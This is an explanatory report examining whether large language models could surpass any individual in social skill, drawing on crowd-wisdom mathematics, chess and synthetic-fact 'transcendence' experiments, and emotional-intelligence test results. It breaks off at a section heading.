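# Whether Aggregate Interaction Can Give an AI System Social Skill Beyond Any Individual

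## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Companies build these models from text that millions of people wrote, and much of that text shows people dealing with one another, including apologies, quarrels, letters of condolence and forum discussions of strangers' break-ups. People now bring the same troubles to chatbots, and nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

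A person learns to handle people from the ones they happen to meet, who mostly resemble them in age, class and background. A model learns from far more exchanges than anyone encounters in a lifetime, among many more kinds of people, though those who write a lot online are over-represented. The strongest claim about social skill is that this breadth could make one system better at handling people than any person is. Part of this has already happened, according to the University of Sydney news item *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), which describes chatbots' communication skills as "now better than most people's". Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, has proposed a mechanism. He told the Association for Psychological Science that a model's sympathetic replies are a synthesis of many people's, and compared the effect to the wisdom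 of crowds, the tendency of a group's average answer to beat those of most of its members. He considers this mechanism mundane, not superhuman.

### Exchanges in one life and in one chatbot

The difference in breadth can be estimated roughly. In the winter of 2024–25, Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues had 13,238 people list everyone they met in person and spoke with or touched on one day (*Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026). The average was 9.1 people, which comes to about 266,000 encounters over eighty years, or 29,200 days. In an older survey in eight European countries, 7,290 participants recorded 97,904 contacts in a day, or 13.4 each, according to *Estimating the impact of school closure on social mixing behaviour*. A conversation of three words was enough to count. At that rate, a lifetime includes about 392,000 encounters. Both surveys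 count people met per day, and someone may talk to the same person several times in a day. If they have three conversations with each person they meet, the lifetime total is between about 0.8 and 1.2 million conversations.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports from OpenAI's own records that users sent ChatGPT 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025. If a conversation takes ten messages from the user, which is a guess, that makes 263 million conversations a day, or more than two hundred human lifetimes of talk even by the higher estimate.

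Comparing word counts avoids the guess. The psychologist Matthias Mehl told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that people speak around 12,700 words a day. The figure comes from *Are women really not more talkative than men* (Tidwell, Mehl and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 631,030 sound recordings of 2,197 people. Eighty years at that rate is about 371 million words. Even if every message to ChatGPT had been one word long, its users would have typed seven times that many words in one day.

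Traffic has probably grown a good deal since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users in August 2026, up from 700 million a year earlier. By November, Adam Fry of OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). People also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

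Most of this traffic has little to do with feelings. Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million messages by topic and put only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. That share of the daily total for June 2025 is 50 million messages, or about four lifetimes of talk a day by the same guess. This correction is too severe, because the human total also includes routine talk, such as exchanges with cashiers. Some chatbots also attract more personal talk. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched as a companion, had held more than 10 billion conversations, most of them about private matters, by the time Nautilus published *Your next new best friend might be a robot*.

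So the claim is right about quantity, but there is more to learn from a conversation with a friend than from a typed question. In the British survey, 70% of contacts between people who meet daily lasted over an hour. Friends talking in person see each other's faces throughout, and someone who gives advice often finds out weeks later whether it was any good. People also learn a lot about each other from novels, films and gossip, which a contact diary doesn't record.

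### Learning from text and learning from reactions

Another weakness of the arithmetic is that it compares conversations a person learned from with conversations a chatbot had but may not have learned from. A system's breadth can come from two sources. Aggregate data is text or other records produced by very many people, which developers use to train one model. Aggregate interaction is the system's own conversations with very many users, when developers use those conversations, or the users' reactions to them, for further training. The 2,627 million daily messages are potential aggregate interaction, but whether the model has learned anything from them depends on how it is trained.

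Developers commonly train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, the procedure lowers the average of

−log p(next word | all the words before it)

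over an enormous collection of text. (Models work with "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The quantity is large when the real next word was one the model had thought unlikely. To predict well what follows "My father died on Tuesday", a model has to pick up how people tend to answer such news, and those answers depend on what people tend to feel. This is how social knowledge could get into a system whose only task is guessing words. The target, though, is what people did write, whether it was kind or clumsy.

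The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into something that gives good replies. Its most important part for social skill is preference training, which rewards the model for replies that people rate higher. Usually, people see two replies to the same message and choose one. Developers fit a second model to these choices, so that it gives any reply A a score r(A), and the chance that people prefer A to B rises with r(A) − r(B). They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. The chatbot is therefore trained on a model of people's choices, including that model's errors. Chatterji and colleagues write that post-training can also include imitation of ideal replies, and rewards from a function that knows the true answer. That last method suits arithmetic, but a quarrel between two sisters has no answer key, so training in social matters has to rely more on what people approve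 of.

A deployed model's weights do not change during a conversation. The model can use what the user wrote earlier in the same chat, and some chatbots keep notes about a user for later chats, but both only add text to the model's input. A conversation changes the weights only if the developer later uses it in training, and ChatGPT's users can opt out of that. The daily message count is therefore an upper limit on how many messages a day OpenAI could use for training, and it does not show how many the company does use.

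If a model trained only on text handles people well, its skill comes from aggregate data, and the result doesn't show whether talking to millions of users adds anything. Most commercial chatbots have been through both stages, so a high score can seldom be attributed to one or the other.

### Which skill

In this report, social skill means the ability to judge, predict or favourably influence what other people feel, think and do. It includes emotional intelligence, which is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, as measured by ability tests. These tests pose problems and score the answers, whereas questionnaires ask people how perceptive they believe they are.

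Neither definition requires the system to feel anything. The word "empathy" can obscure this because psychologists use it for several things. The psychologist Mark Davis, who has argued for splitting up the term, distinguishes perspective taking (forming an internal model of another person's thoughts or feelings), vicarious affect (having a similar emotion set off in oneself), and compassion (concern for someone's well-being). A system could be excellent at working out why a widower is angry with the hospital without having any vicarious affect. Only its understanding of his anger and what it then does for him count as skill.

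Judging and influencing are separate abilities, and a system may have one without much of the other. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them in its definition of social intelligence, which covers inferring mental states, producing behaviour that suits the situation, and staying in character. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's start-up has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing people and Jamie has worked three weekends in a row. The model has to write down what each of them is probably feeling and then give Alex's next line. A model could describe Jamie's unease correctly and still have Alex say something useless. Across fifteen models, Wang and colleagues found behaviour much weaker than understanding. Their human judges complained most about failures to act, such as not calming conflicts or not addressing problems. The number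 of complaints is a loose measure of the gap, because it partly reflects what the judges cared about most.

### Better than whom

"Beyond any individual" can mean better than the average person, better than every person tested, or better than the best specialist at each task, and these are very different achievements.

The University of Sydney's phrase, "better than most people's", belongs near the bottom of this range. Thornton's comparison with crowds does too, because a crowd's average beats most of its members but may not beat the best of them. A system could meet this standard and still be less helpful in a crisis than a person's more sensible friends.

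If a system beats every person tested, the strength of that result depends on how many people the researchers tested. Suppose a system is better than 99% of the population. The chance that it beats all of n people picked at random is 0.99 to the power n, which is 82% for 20 people and below 1% for 500. The strength of the result also depends on who took part, because students and paid online participants are easier to beat than people whose job is to calm others down.

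To be better than the best specialist at each task, a system would have to counsel better than the best crisis counsellor, negotiate better than the best negotiator, and guess what someone is thinking better than their spouse of thirty years, who is a specialist in that one person. No human meets this standard, because nobody is best at everything. A system that came second to the specialist at every task would also fall short, even though it would have a range that no person has. Whether to call that "beyond any individual" is partly a matter of definition. Anyone who can reach the specialist would still do better to see the specialist, but most people usually cannot reach one.

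### Three yardsticks

Researchers also differ in what they count as success. Some measure agreement with a crowd. In consensus scoring, as psychologists call it, many people or a panel choose the best answer, and the popular choice counts as correct. Votes on which of two replies is better also measure agreement with a crowd. *Social Arena* uses 17,676 such votes over 5,702 scenes, with at least three judges for each comparison. It ranks models only against one another, so it cannot show that any of them outdoes a person. Agreement with a crowd also doesn't measure whether the crowd is right, and a system that noticed something most people miss would lose marks for it.

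Another way to measure social skill is to compare a system's answers with ones set independently of any vote on the test. The correct answer may be what the person in the story later said they had felt, what participants in an experiment did, or what a psychological theory implies. A system can then be right where most people are wrong, but the test doesn't measure whether it could use the right answer well in a conversation with a real person. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize multiple-choice tests for reducing a social situation to picking from a list.

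The remaining measure is the effect on a real person. Researchers compare people who dealt with the system to people who dealt with a human or with nobody, and look for changes in things such as their mood, their opinions, or whether they called their brother. This measure is closest to what people ordinarily mean by being good with others, but it is slow and expensive to use. The result also depends on what the researchers measure and when. For example, a chat could bring relief ten minutes later but leave a friendship worse off after six months.

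A result therefore means little unless it is clear whom the system beat and on what measure. The hardest combination is helping real people more than the best specialists do. The easiest is scoring higher than the average person on agreement with a crowd, which is not very surprising for a model built from that crowd's writing.

Critics of the strong claim have four main objections. What suits people on average may not suit the person in the conversation. Text leaves out gesture and much of the voice; Mehl told Rajalakshmi that spoken words carry a presence and tone that typed ones often lack. People may approve of a reply that does them no good, and Thornton expects AI support mostly to reinforce what its users already think. Finally, a high score on a familiar kind of test does not show skill in a new situation, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Even among the invented scenes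 of *Social Arena*, the ranking of the models changed from one social context to another.

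## How a model that imitates people can surpass all of them: chess games and invented facts

The standard example of the wisdom of crowds comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) reported that the middle of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014) checked Galton's worksheets for *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* and found small copying errors. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, exactly the average of all the guesses.

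Most visitors did much worse. A quarter of the guesses were 1,162 pounds or less, another quarter were 1,236 or more, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 62 pounds. If people err independently and are as likely to guess high as low, their errors largely cancel, and the typical error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of guesses. For these 787 guesses, that is 62/√787, or 2.2 pounds.

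The crowd did not beat everyone, though. One visitor guessed 1,197 pounds and won. With so many guesses close to the right weight, someone was likely to hit it by luck, and the winner would probably have done worse than the crowd's average on the next ox. Testing whether a crowd beats its best member therefore requires scoring both over many questions.

### Independent and shared mistakes

The same arithmetic works for choices. Suppose a man asks five friends whether an apology to his brother would help or make things worse, and each friend is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly three friends are right 34.6% of the time (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²), exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 friends, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this figure approaches 100% as the group grows,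 provided that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their mistakes are independent.

People's judgments are rarely independent. The friends may never have discussed the brother with each other and still make the same mistake, because they have all heard only one side of the quarrel. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives shared evidence and shared concepts as common causes that lead voters to make the same errors.

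Suppose three quarrels in four are what they seem, and each friend judges those correctly 70% of the time. In the remaining quarter, the story everyone heard is misleading, and each friend is right only 30% of the time. Each friend is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But a majority of five is now right 67% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of a million does no better, because a large group gets nearly every misleading case wrong. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a similar result for questions with many possible answers, such as the weight of an ox. Larger groups do better if their members tend to be competent, but their accuracy levels off below 100% when some circumstances mislead everyone.

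A short formula gives the loss for guesses at a quantity. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average of n people's guesses is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent guesses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.1, the guesses of Galton's 787 visitors would have been equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the typical error of their average would have been 20 pounds instead of 2.2. Adding more visitors could never have made them equivalent to more than ten.

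Researchers run into this ceiling when they poll several language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more alike in their mistakes.

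Voting still helps when the voters make different errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and agreement among different models was the best method tested for picking a correct one, except on benchmarks that were already nearly solved. Errors that the models shared still limited how well this worked. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) adds that a human crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster is often modest, and that its reputation may owe something to a few striking successes, of which Galton's ox is surely one.

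### Why exact imitation is not enough

A language model is not a poll, but training on many people's behaviour can turn it into something close to one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this lets a model outdo the people it imitates. They call the people who produced the data "experts", even if they are beginners. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses each possible output y, such as a move, with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward function r(x, y) scores each output, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over the test inputs. A model f̂ that learned from k experts achieves transcendence if

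R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, k.

The model must do better on average than the best of its teachers.

Their Proposition 1 rules this out for a perfect imitator. If every expert contributes equally to the data on every input, the model that predicts the data best is the one that reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Because average reward is computed directly from these probabilities, the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

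R(f̂) = (1/k) [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ max R(fᵢ).

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a model that copied people's habits in exact proportion would blunder as often as they do on average.

A model that imitates people can surpass them, depending on how a program uses the model's probabilities. With the temperature set to 1, the program picks each move or word with the probability the model gives it. A lower temperature τ favours the likelier options, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Near temperature 0, the program almost always picks the likeliest option.

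Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move, and each finds it 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one plays a move that loses a rook and the other plays a move that loses a bishop. A model that imitates both gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At temperature 1, it plays as badly as the players do. At temperature 0.1, it plays the good move 90% of the time, and near 0 it always does. Lowering the temperature on a model of just one of the players would make its play worse, because that player's most frequent move is the blunder.

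This works as a vote because a move's probability in the model is its share of the teachers' choices, and a low temperature picks the move with the largest share, even if that share is only 40%. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always choosing the most likely option beats the best expert. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. If both players overlook the same trap, the model gives the blunder a probability of 60% and, near temperature 0, plays it every time.

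Zhang and colleagues show that a model can also surpass a single teacher who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. The random moves are spread across many options, so the best move remains the most common. When a model surpasses a group of teachers, then, it may not have benefited from their number.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Chess is a good test of this theory because ratings measure a player's skill from wins and losses. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free online chess server. They made three training sets by leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then trained ChessFormer, a small model with 50 million weights, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on). They did not give the model the rules, the players' ratings or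 the board positions.

They then played each model 300 times against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strength levels whose ratings they had measured on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for the 1000 model is about 1450.) They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

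The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model against the weakest Stockfish level, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model played Stockfish's first choice in 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

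Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. The weaker players would then mostly share the same weaknesses, such as not understanding a type of position, and a vote among them cannot correct a shared weakness. To check this, the researchers looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games and found that players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose.

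That is fairly weak evidence, because it rests on three data sets and mostly leaves out the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. Variety might also fall just because better players make fewer mistakes. A simulation in the same paper gives more direct evidence because it varied the disagreement itself. Five artificial experts labelled data with random errors, and the model trained on their labels beat the best of them when they disagreed a lot and the temperature was low.

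Results in *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a newer chess model, count against another possible explanation, that such a small network cannot play much above 1500 whatever its data. The new model was rated 363 points above the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500, but only 166 points above Chess-GPT. Chess-GPT is the same size as ChessFormer and also learned from written game records, though without the 1500 limit. A network of this size can therefore play better than ChessFormer did, which suggests that the data or the training held ChessFormer back.

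A rating of 1500 is typical of an amateur, so these models outplayed the people they learned from but remained far below the best human players. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. This limit matters for social skill because chatbots learn from text by gifted counsellors as well as clumsy strangers, and a chatbot would have to beat the best of them to achieve transcendence. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this is evidence that the models made fewer errors, not that they surpassed anyone.

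ChessFormer learned only from aggregate data, and nobody corrected the games it played itself. There are theoretical reasons to think such correction would help. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that when a teacher makes random errors, copying the teacher's examples can be worse than having the teacher respond to the learner's own attempts.

### Three routes past the teachers

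*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. The others are skill selection, in which the model follows whichever source knows the subject, and skill generalisation, in which it combines what different sources know. The researchers tested all three in a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things, linked by 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Because the names were invented, a model could not have seen these facts in pretraining. The researchers simulated experts with their own true and false beliefs about this world, generated millions of short paragraphs from those beliefs, and trained existing language models on this text.

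Denoising works only when the experts answer questions on the same topics and make independent errors, and when the model is asked the kinds of questions found in its training data. In this test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

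Sources who are wrong four times out of five can produce a model that is usually right. About twenty of the 100 experts name the correct place of death, while the other eighty are spread over many wrong places, so the correct one gets the most votes. If thirty experts had believed the same legend, the model would have repeated it.

When someone fails to get a job, one friend might make a joke, another might talk about their own career, and a third might promise that something better will turn up. If most of them also say that they are sorry and that it must be disappointing, a vote keeps that part and drops the rest. This is roughly Thornton's wisdom-of-crowds account of chatbot sympathy. But if most people give advice too early, the model will do so nearly every time. The vote is also less clear-cut than in chess, because a model chooses one word at a time and people phrase the same thought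 in many ways.

Selection does not need independent errors, but it does need people to write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for the case of two experts, a and b. Let r(a) and r(b) be their average rewards on an input x, and let g(a) and g(b) be the shares of the data on x that come from each. A model that reproduces this mixture can beat both only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

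where E is the average over the test inputs. In other words, whoever is better on a subject must, on the whole, also be the one who writes more about it.

Suppose a divorce lawyer is right about custody 90% of the time and about grief 10% of the time, and a bereavement counsellor is the reverse. Each is right 50% of the time across both subjects. If they write equally often about both, a model that imitates them is also right 50% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on the subject they know better, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, more often than either expert, even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 does not apply to this second case because the experts do not contribute equally to every subject.

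The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were also right about grief 80% of the time, she would score 85% overall and the model 81%, although the inequality would still hold.

In the invented world, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts were enough for near-perfect accuracy, as long as there were many of them and they kept closely to their own subjects. It is much less clear that people who write about relationships keep to what they know. Someone who answers hundreds of posts about break-ups may have long experience of them, or just strong opinions and free time. Ordinary training does not give a model any way to distinguish the two. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates each contributor's reliability from their identity, without quality labels, but it needs a record of who contributed what.

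### Questions that nobody in the data could answer

Denoising and selection work on questions that the training data covers. Only generalisation lets a model answer a question that none of its sources could have answered. Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation with two-hop questions, which take two facts to answer, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. In the test questions, one simulated expert knew who wrote the film and another knew the writer's awards, but no expert knew both. The training data contained these separate facts and up to 80,000 other two-hop examples in which a single expert knew both parts, so the model could learn how such questions work.

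Their account of why a model might learn to combine facts rests on simplicity. A model could memorise the answer to every two-hop example separately, which takes one entry per example. Alternatively, it could store the single facts and a general rule for chaining them. If training favours simpler solutions, the model should prefer the rule once

number of two-hop examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of the rule.

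With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, that holds unless the rule costs as much as some 25,500 entries.

The results were more modest than this suggests. The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the two-hop questions that crossed from one expert to another. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step (the screenwriter's name) before answering, it scored over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because some expert could answer each step. Many current chatbots also write out intermediate steps, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to their performance, although it comes from a model with only a billion weights.

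As a social example, suppose some people have written about how farming families hand over their land, and others about how early dementia affects a parent's decisions. A daughter asks how to talk about the farm's future with her father, who has begun to forget things. If nobody in the data has dealt with both at once, good advice has to combine the two. The strong claim about breadth most needs this kind of skill, because no single person has seen all the pieces. It was also the hardest of the three skills to produce in the experiment. A model that combines facts this way still relies on things that somebody knew. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would find something that none of its sources had.

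### When there is no agreed score

Social questions are often linked, and voting on each one separately can give incoherent advice. Dietrich and List show this with a pattern that also fits a quarrel. Three friends consider whether a man is ashamed, whether he should be left alone if he is ashamed, and whether to leave him alone. Ann says yes to all three. Bob agrees that he is ashamed but doesn't think shame is a reason to stay away, so he would visit. Carol agrees that he should be left alone if he is ashamed but doesn't think he is, so she would visit too. Each friend is consistent, but majorities hold that he is ashamed, that he should be left alone if he is ashamed, and that they should visit him.

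Dietrich and List prove that no voting rule can always avoid this contradiction while meeting a few modest conditions, such as counting everyone equally. A language model may avoid it, because each word it writes depends on the words before. But its advice could then depend on which question it considers first.

A more basic difficulty is the reward function r. Chess has checkmate, and the invented world has a complete list of its facts. Without such a standard, it makes no sense to say that a model did better than its best teacher. Some social questions have answers that anyone can check, such as whether the brother accepted the apology. For others, such as whether to tell a dying friend an unwelcome truth, people disagree about whether a correct answer exists. According to *Jury Theorems*, the mathematics requires only a standard that a society settled before the vote, not moral truths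 that hold independently of people.

But it is often unclear which standard applies. Comforting a wife tonight and helping her marriage over the next year call for different reward functions, and a model could surpass everyone on one and do worse than most people on the other.

Consensus scoring does not solve this, because a model that always gives the most common answer would get full marks as long as the people who set the standard resembled the people who wrote the training data.

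## Tests of emotional intelligence with fixed answers

Psychologists have multiple-choice tests of emotional intelligence in which each item describes a short scene. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves the place where Alfonso works, and the test-taker chooses whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief. In another, someone has just started a job where nobody is very friendly. The options are to see friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave.

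In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models answered 81% of the items correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

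| Test | Task | Source of the right answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Pick the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Pick the likeliest emotion, or its likeliest cause | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Pick the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
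| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Pick two thoughts in response to a setback at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | Pick a way to deal with an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The validation studies had between 112 and 200 participants each, mostly students, university staff and paid online workers. Schlegel and colleagues compare the models with the average participant and do not report the best person's score, but the spread of scores allows a rough estimate of how many people matched the models. On the test of emotion understanding, the models' average was 1.4 standard deviations above the participants' average. If scores followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 200 participants would have done at least as well as the models on that test, along with about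 29 of 180 on the test of blended emotions and hardly anyone on the test of emotion management.

These tests also distinguish poorly between people. When Schlegel and colleagues gave them to new participants, using short versions of two, the tests' internal consistency ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Internal consistency is near 1 when people who do well on some items also do well on the others. A test with a value of 0.41 can barely distinguish a perceptive person from an average one, so it can't show that a model surpasses the most perceptive people.

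### Who decides which answer is right

*What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* explains why establishing a correct answer is the hardest problem in the field, using an example like this one. An employee swallows her anger when her boss criticises her. She has managed her emotions well if she wants to stay on good terms with him, but she may have managed them badly if she wants to keep her self-respect.

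The designers of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test first proposed using general consensus to decide the correct answers, as they recall in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*. They reasoned that emotional expressions and language had evolved, so what most people see in a face should be a good guide to what it expresses. Consensus became the most widely used way of scoring such tests, according to *QEPro*, which introduces a test for French managers.

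Critics objected that a consensus might fail to identify people who are especially good at understanding emotions. Suppose a woman is ashamed, but 70% of people see sadness in her face, 20% see anger and 10% see shame. In one common form of consensus scoring, an answer earns the share of people who chose it, so someone who notices her shame gets 0.1 points and someone who sees sadness gets 0.7. Always giving the most popular answer earns the highest possible total, so nobody can score higher than a vote of the crowd, however perceptive they are.

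A model could still beat every individual on such a test, because no individual gives the typical answer every time. But this would show only that the model's answers were more typical than anyone else's, and pretraining teaches models to predict typical answers. Scoring by the most common answer is also biased against smaller subgroups, as Barchard and Russell show in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*. If two groups among the people who set the consensus read a face differently, the larger group's reading is scored as correct.

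In response, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test used experts' answers instead of the public's. If 81% of the experts chose an answer, a test-taker who chose it received 0.81 points. Under this scoring, a model can do better than ordinary people but not better than the experts.

In this weaker form, the objection applies to only one of the five tests in the table, the test of emotion management. The answers to the other four come from theories, so a test-taker can be right where most people are wrong. People are often wrong on these tests, and averaged only 45% on the management part of the Geneva test. Across the four tests, the models averaged 81% and people 57%, so the models' lead does not depend on agreeing with a crowd.

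Theory-based answers have a different weakness because the theories are in the textbooks. In one item of the Geneva test's regulation part, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. The helpful thoughts are that bosses are never fully satisfied and that the client was very pleased. The harmful ones are that you should have been better organised and that your boss is always unfair. Psychologists have published lists of such coping strategies, and a model has probably been trained on far more of this literature than a student in a validation study has read. Psychiatric Times' *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026) makes this point about such tests in general, describing chatbots as superb test-takers with access to almost everything ever written about emotional intelligence, but often inept in conversations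 with real people.

The instructions may have put people at a further disadvantage. The regulation part asks people which thoughts they would have, so those who tend to blame themselves lose points for answering honestly, even if they know that self-blame does not help. The models were told to choose the correct option, according to Schlegel and colleagues' summary of the instructions. Part of the models' 30-point lead on this test may therefore come from people reporting their own habits while the models chose the best answer.

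### Reading emotions from photographs of eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test consists of 36 black-and-white photographs showing only the area around a person's eyes. Test-takers choose which of four words best describes what the person in each photograph is thinking or feeling. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through the test 100 times and compared its answers with published answers from 17,680 people. The model's average score was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for people. On a newer multiracial version with 37 colour photographs, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.62 for 9,295 people. In half of the runs, the model first received ten photographs from the data set with their answers, but it did almost as well without them (0.89 and 0.81).

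In Akben and colleagues' summary table, the best person outscored GPT-4o's best run on both versions of the test, by 1.00 to 0.97 on the original and 0.97 to 0.92 on the multiracial version. This contradicts their conclusion that the model's accuracy on such tests surpasses that of any individual. Judging from the spread of the scores, roughly one person in eleven did at least as well as the model's average on the original test, and one in twenty on the multiracial version. The true shares may be lower, because a few very low scores widen the spread.

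A perfect score does not prove that a person reads eyes better than GPT-4o. Someone who gets each photograph right 90% of the time, like the model, has about a 2% chance of getting all 36 right (0.9³⁶). Among 17,680 people, several probably did so by luck. To find out whether some people are reliably better than the model, researchers would have to retest the top scorers with new photographs.

The consensus objection applies fully to the original test. The photographs came from magazines, as Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*. The test's developers chose the target words, and at least five of eight judges had to pick a word for it to count as correct, according to *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing*. The right answer is therefore what most of the judges saw in the eyes, regardless of what the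 person in the photograph felt.

### Why repeated runs do not make a crowd

Akben and colleagues also took the most popular answer for each photograph from crowds of 5 to 90 people, and did the same with runs of GPT-4o. By their statistical estimates, crowds of people were right 99.8% of the time on the original test and 96.0% on the multiracial version, compared with 95.9% and 92.4% for crowds of GPT-4o runs. The human figure for the original test is less impressive than it looks, because a small crowd of human judges set the correct answers.

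Voting improves people's results much more than GPT-4o's because people's mistakes differ. Runs of GPT-4o all use the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Strachan and colleagues found that when the model misread a face, it chose the same wrong word much more consistently than people did. If nine in ten runs label a threatening face "angry", the majority vote of 90 runs will also be "angry".

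The vote corrects only mistakes that the model makes in a minority of its runs, much as a lower temperature would. On the multiracial version of the test, larger groups of runs did no better than small ones.

Even if GPT-4o has absorbed the judgments of millions of people, it performs on this task about as well as a small group. The equations that Akben and colleagues fitted to their results predict that fewer than five people voting together would match the model on the original test, and that eight or nine would match it on the multiracial version.

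Adding about one GPT-4o run for every ten people in a crowd raised the estimated accuracy on the multiracial version from 96.0% to 97.1%. The model must therefore have been right about some photographs on which the human vote was wrong or close. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model's answers do not simply match the majority's.

### Items that a model may have seen before

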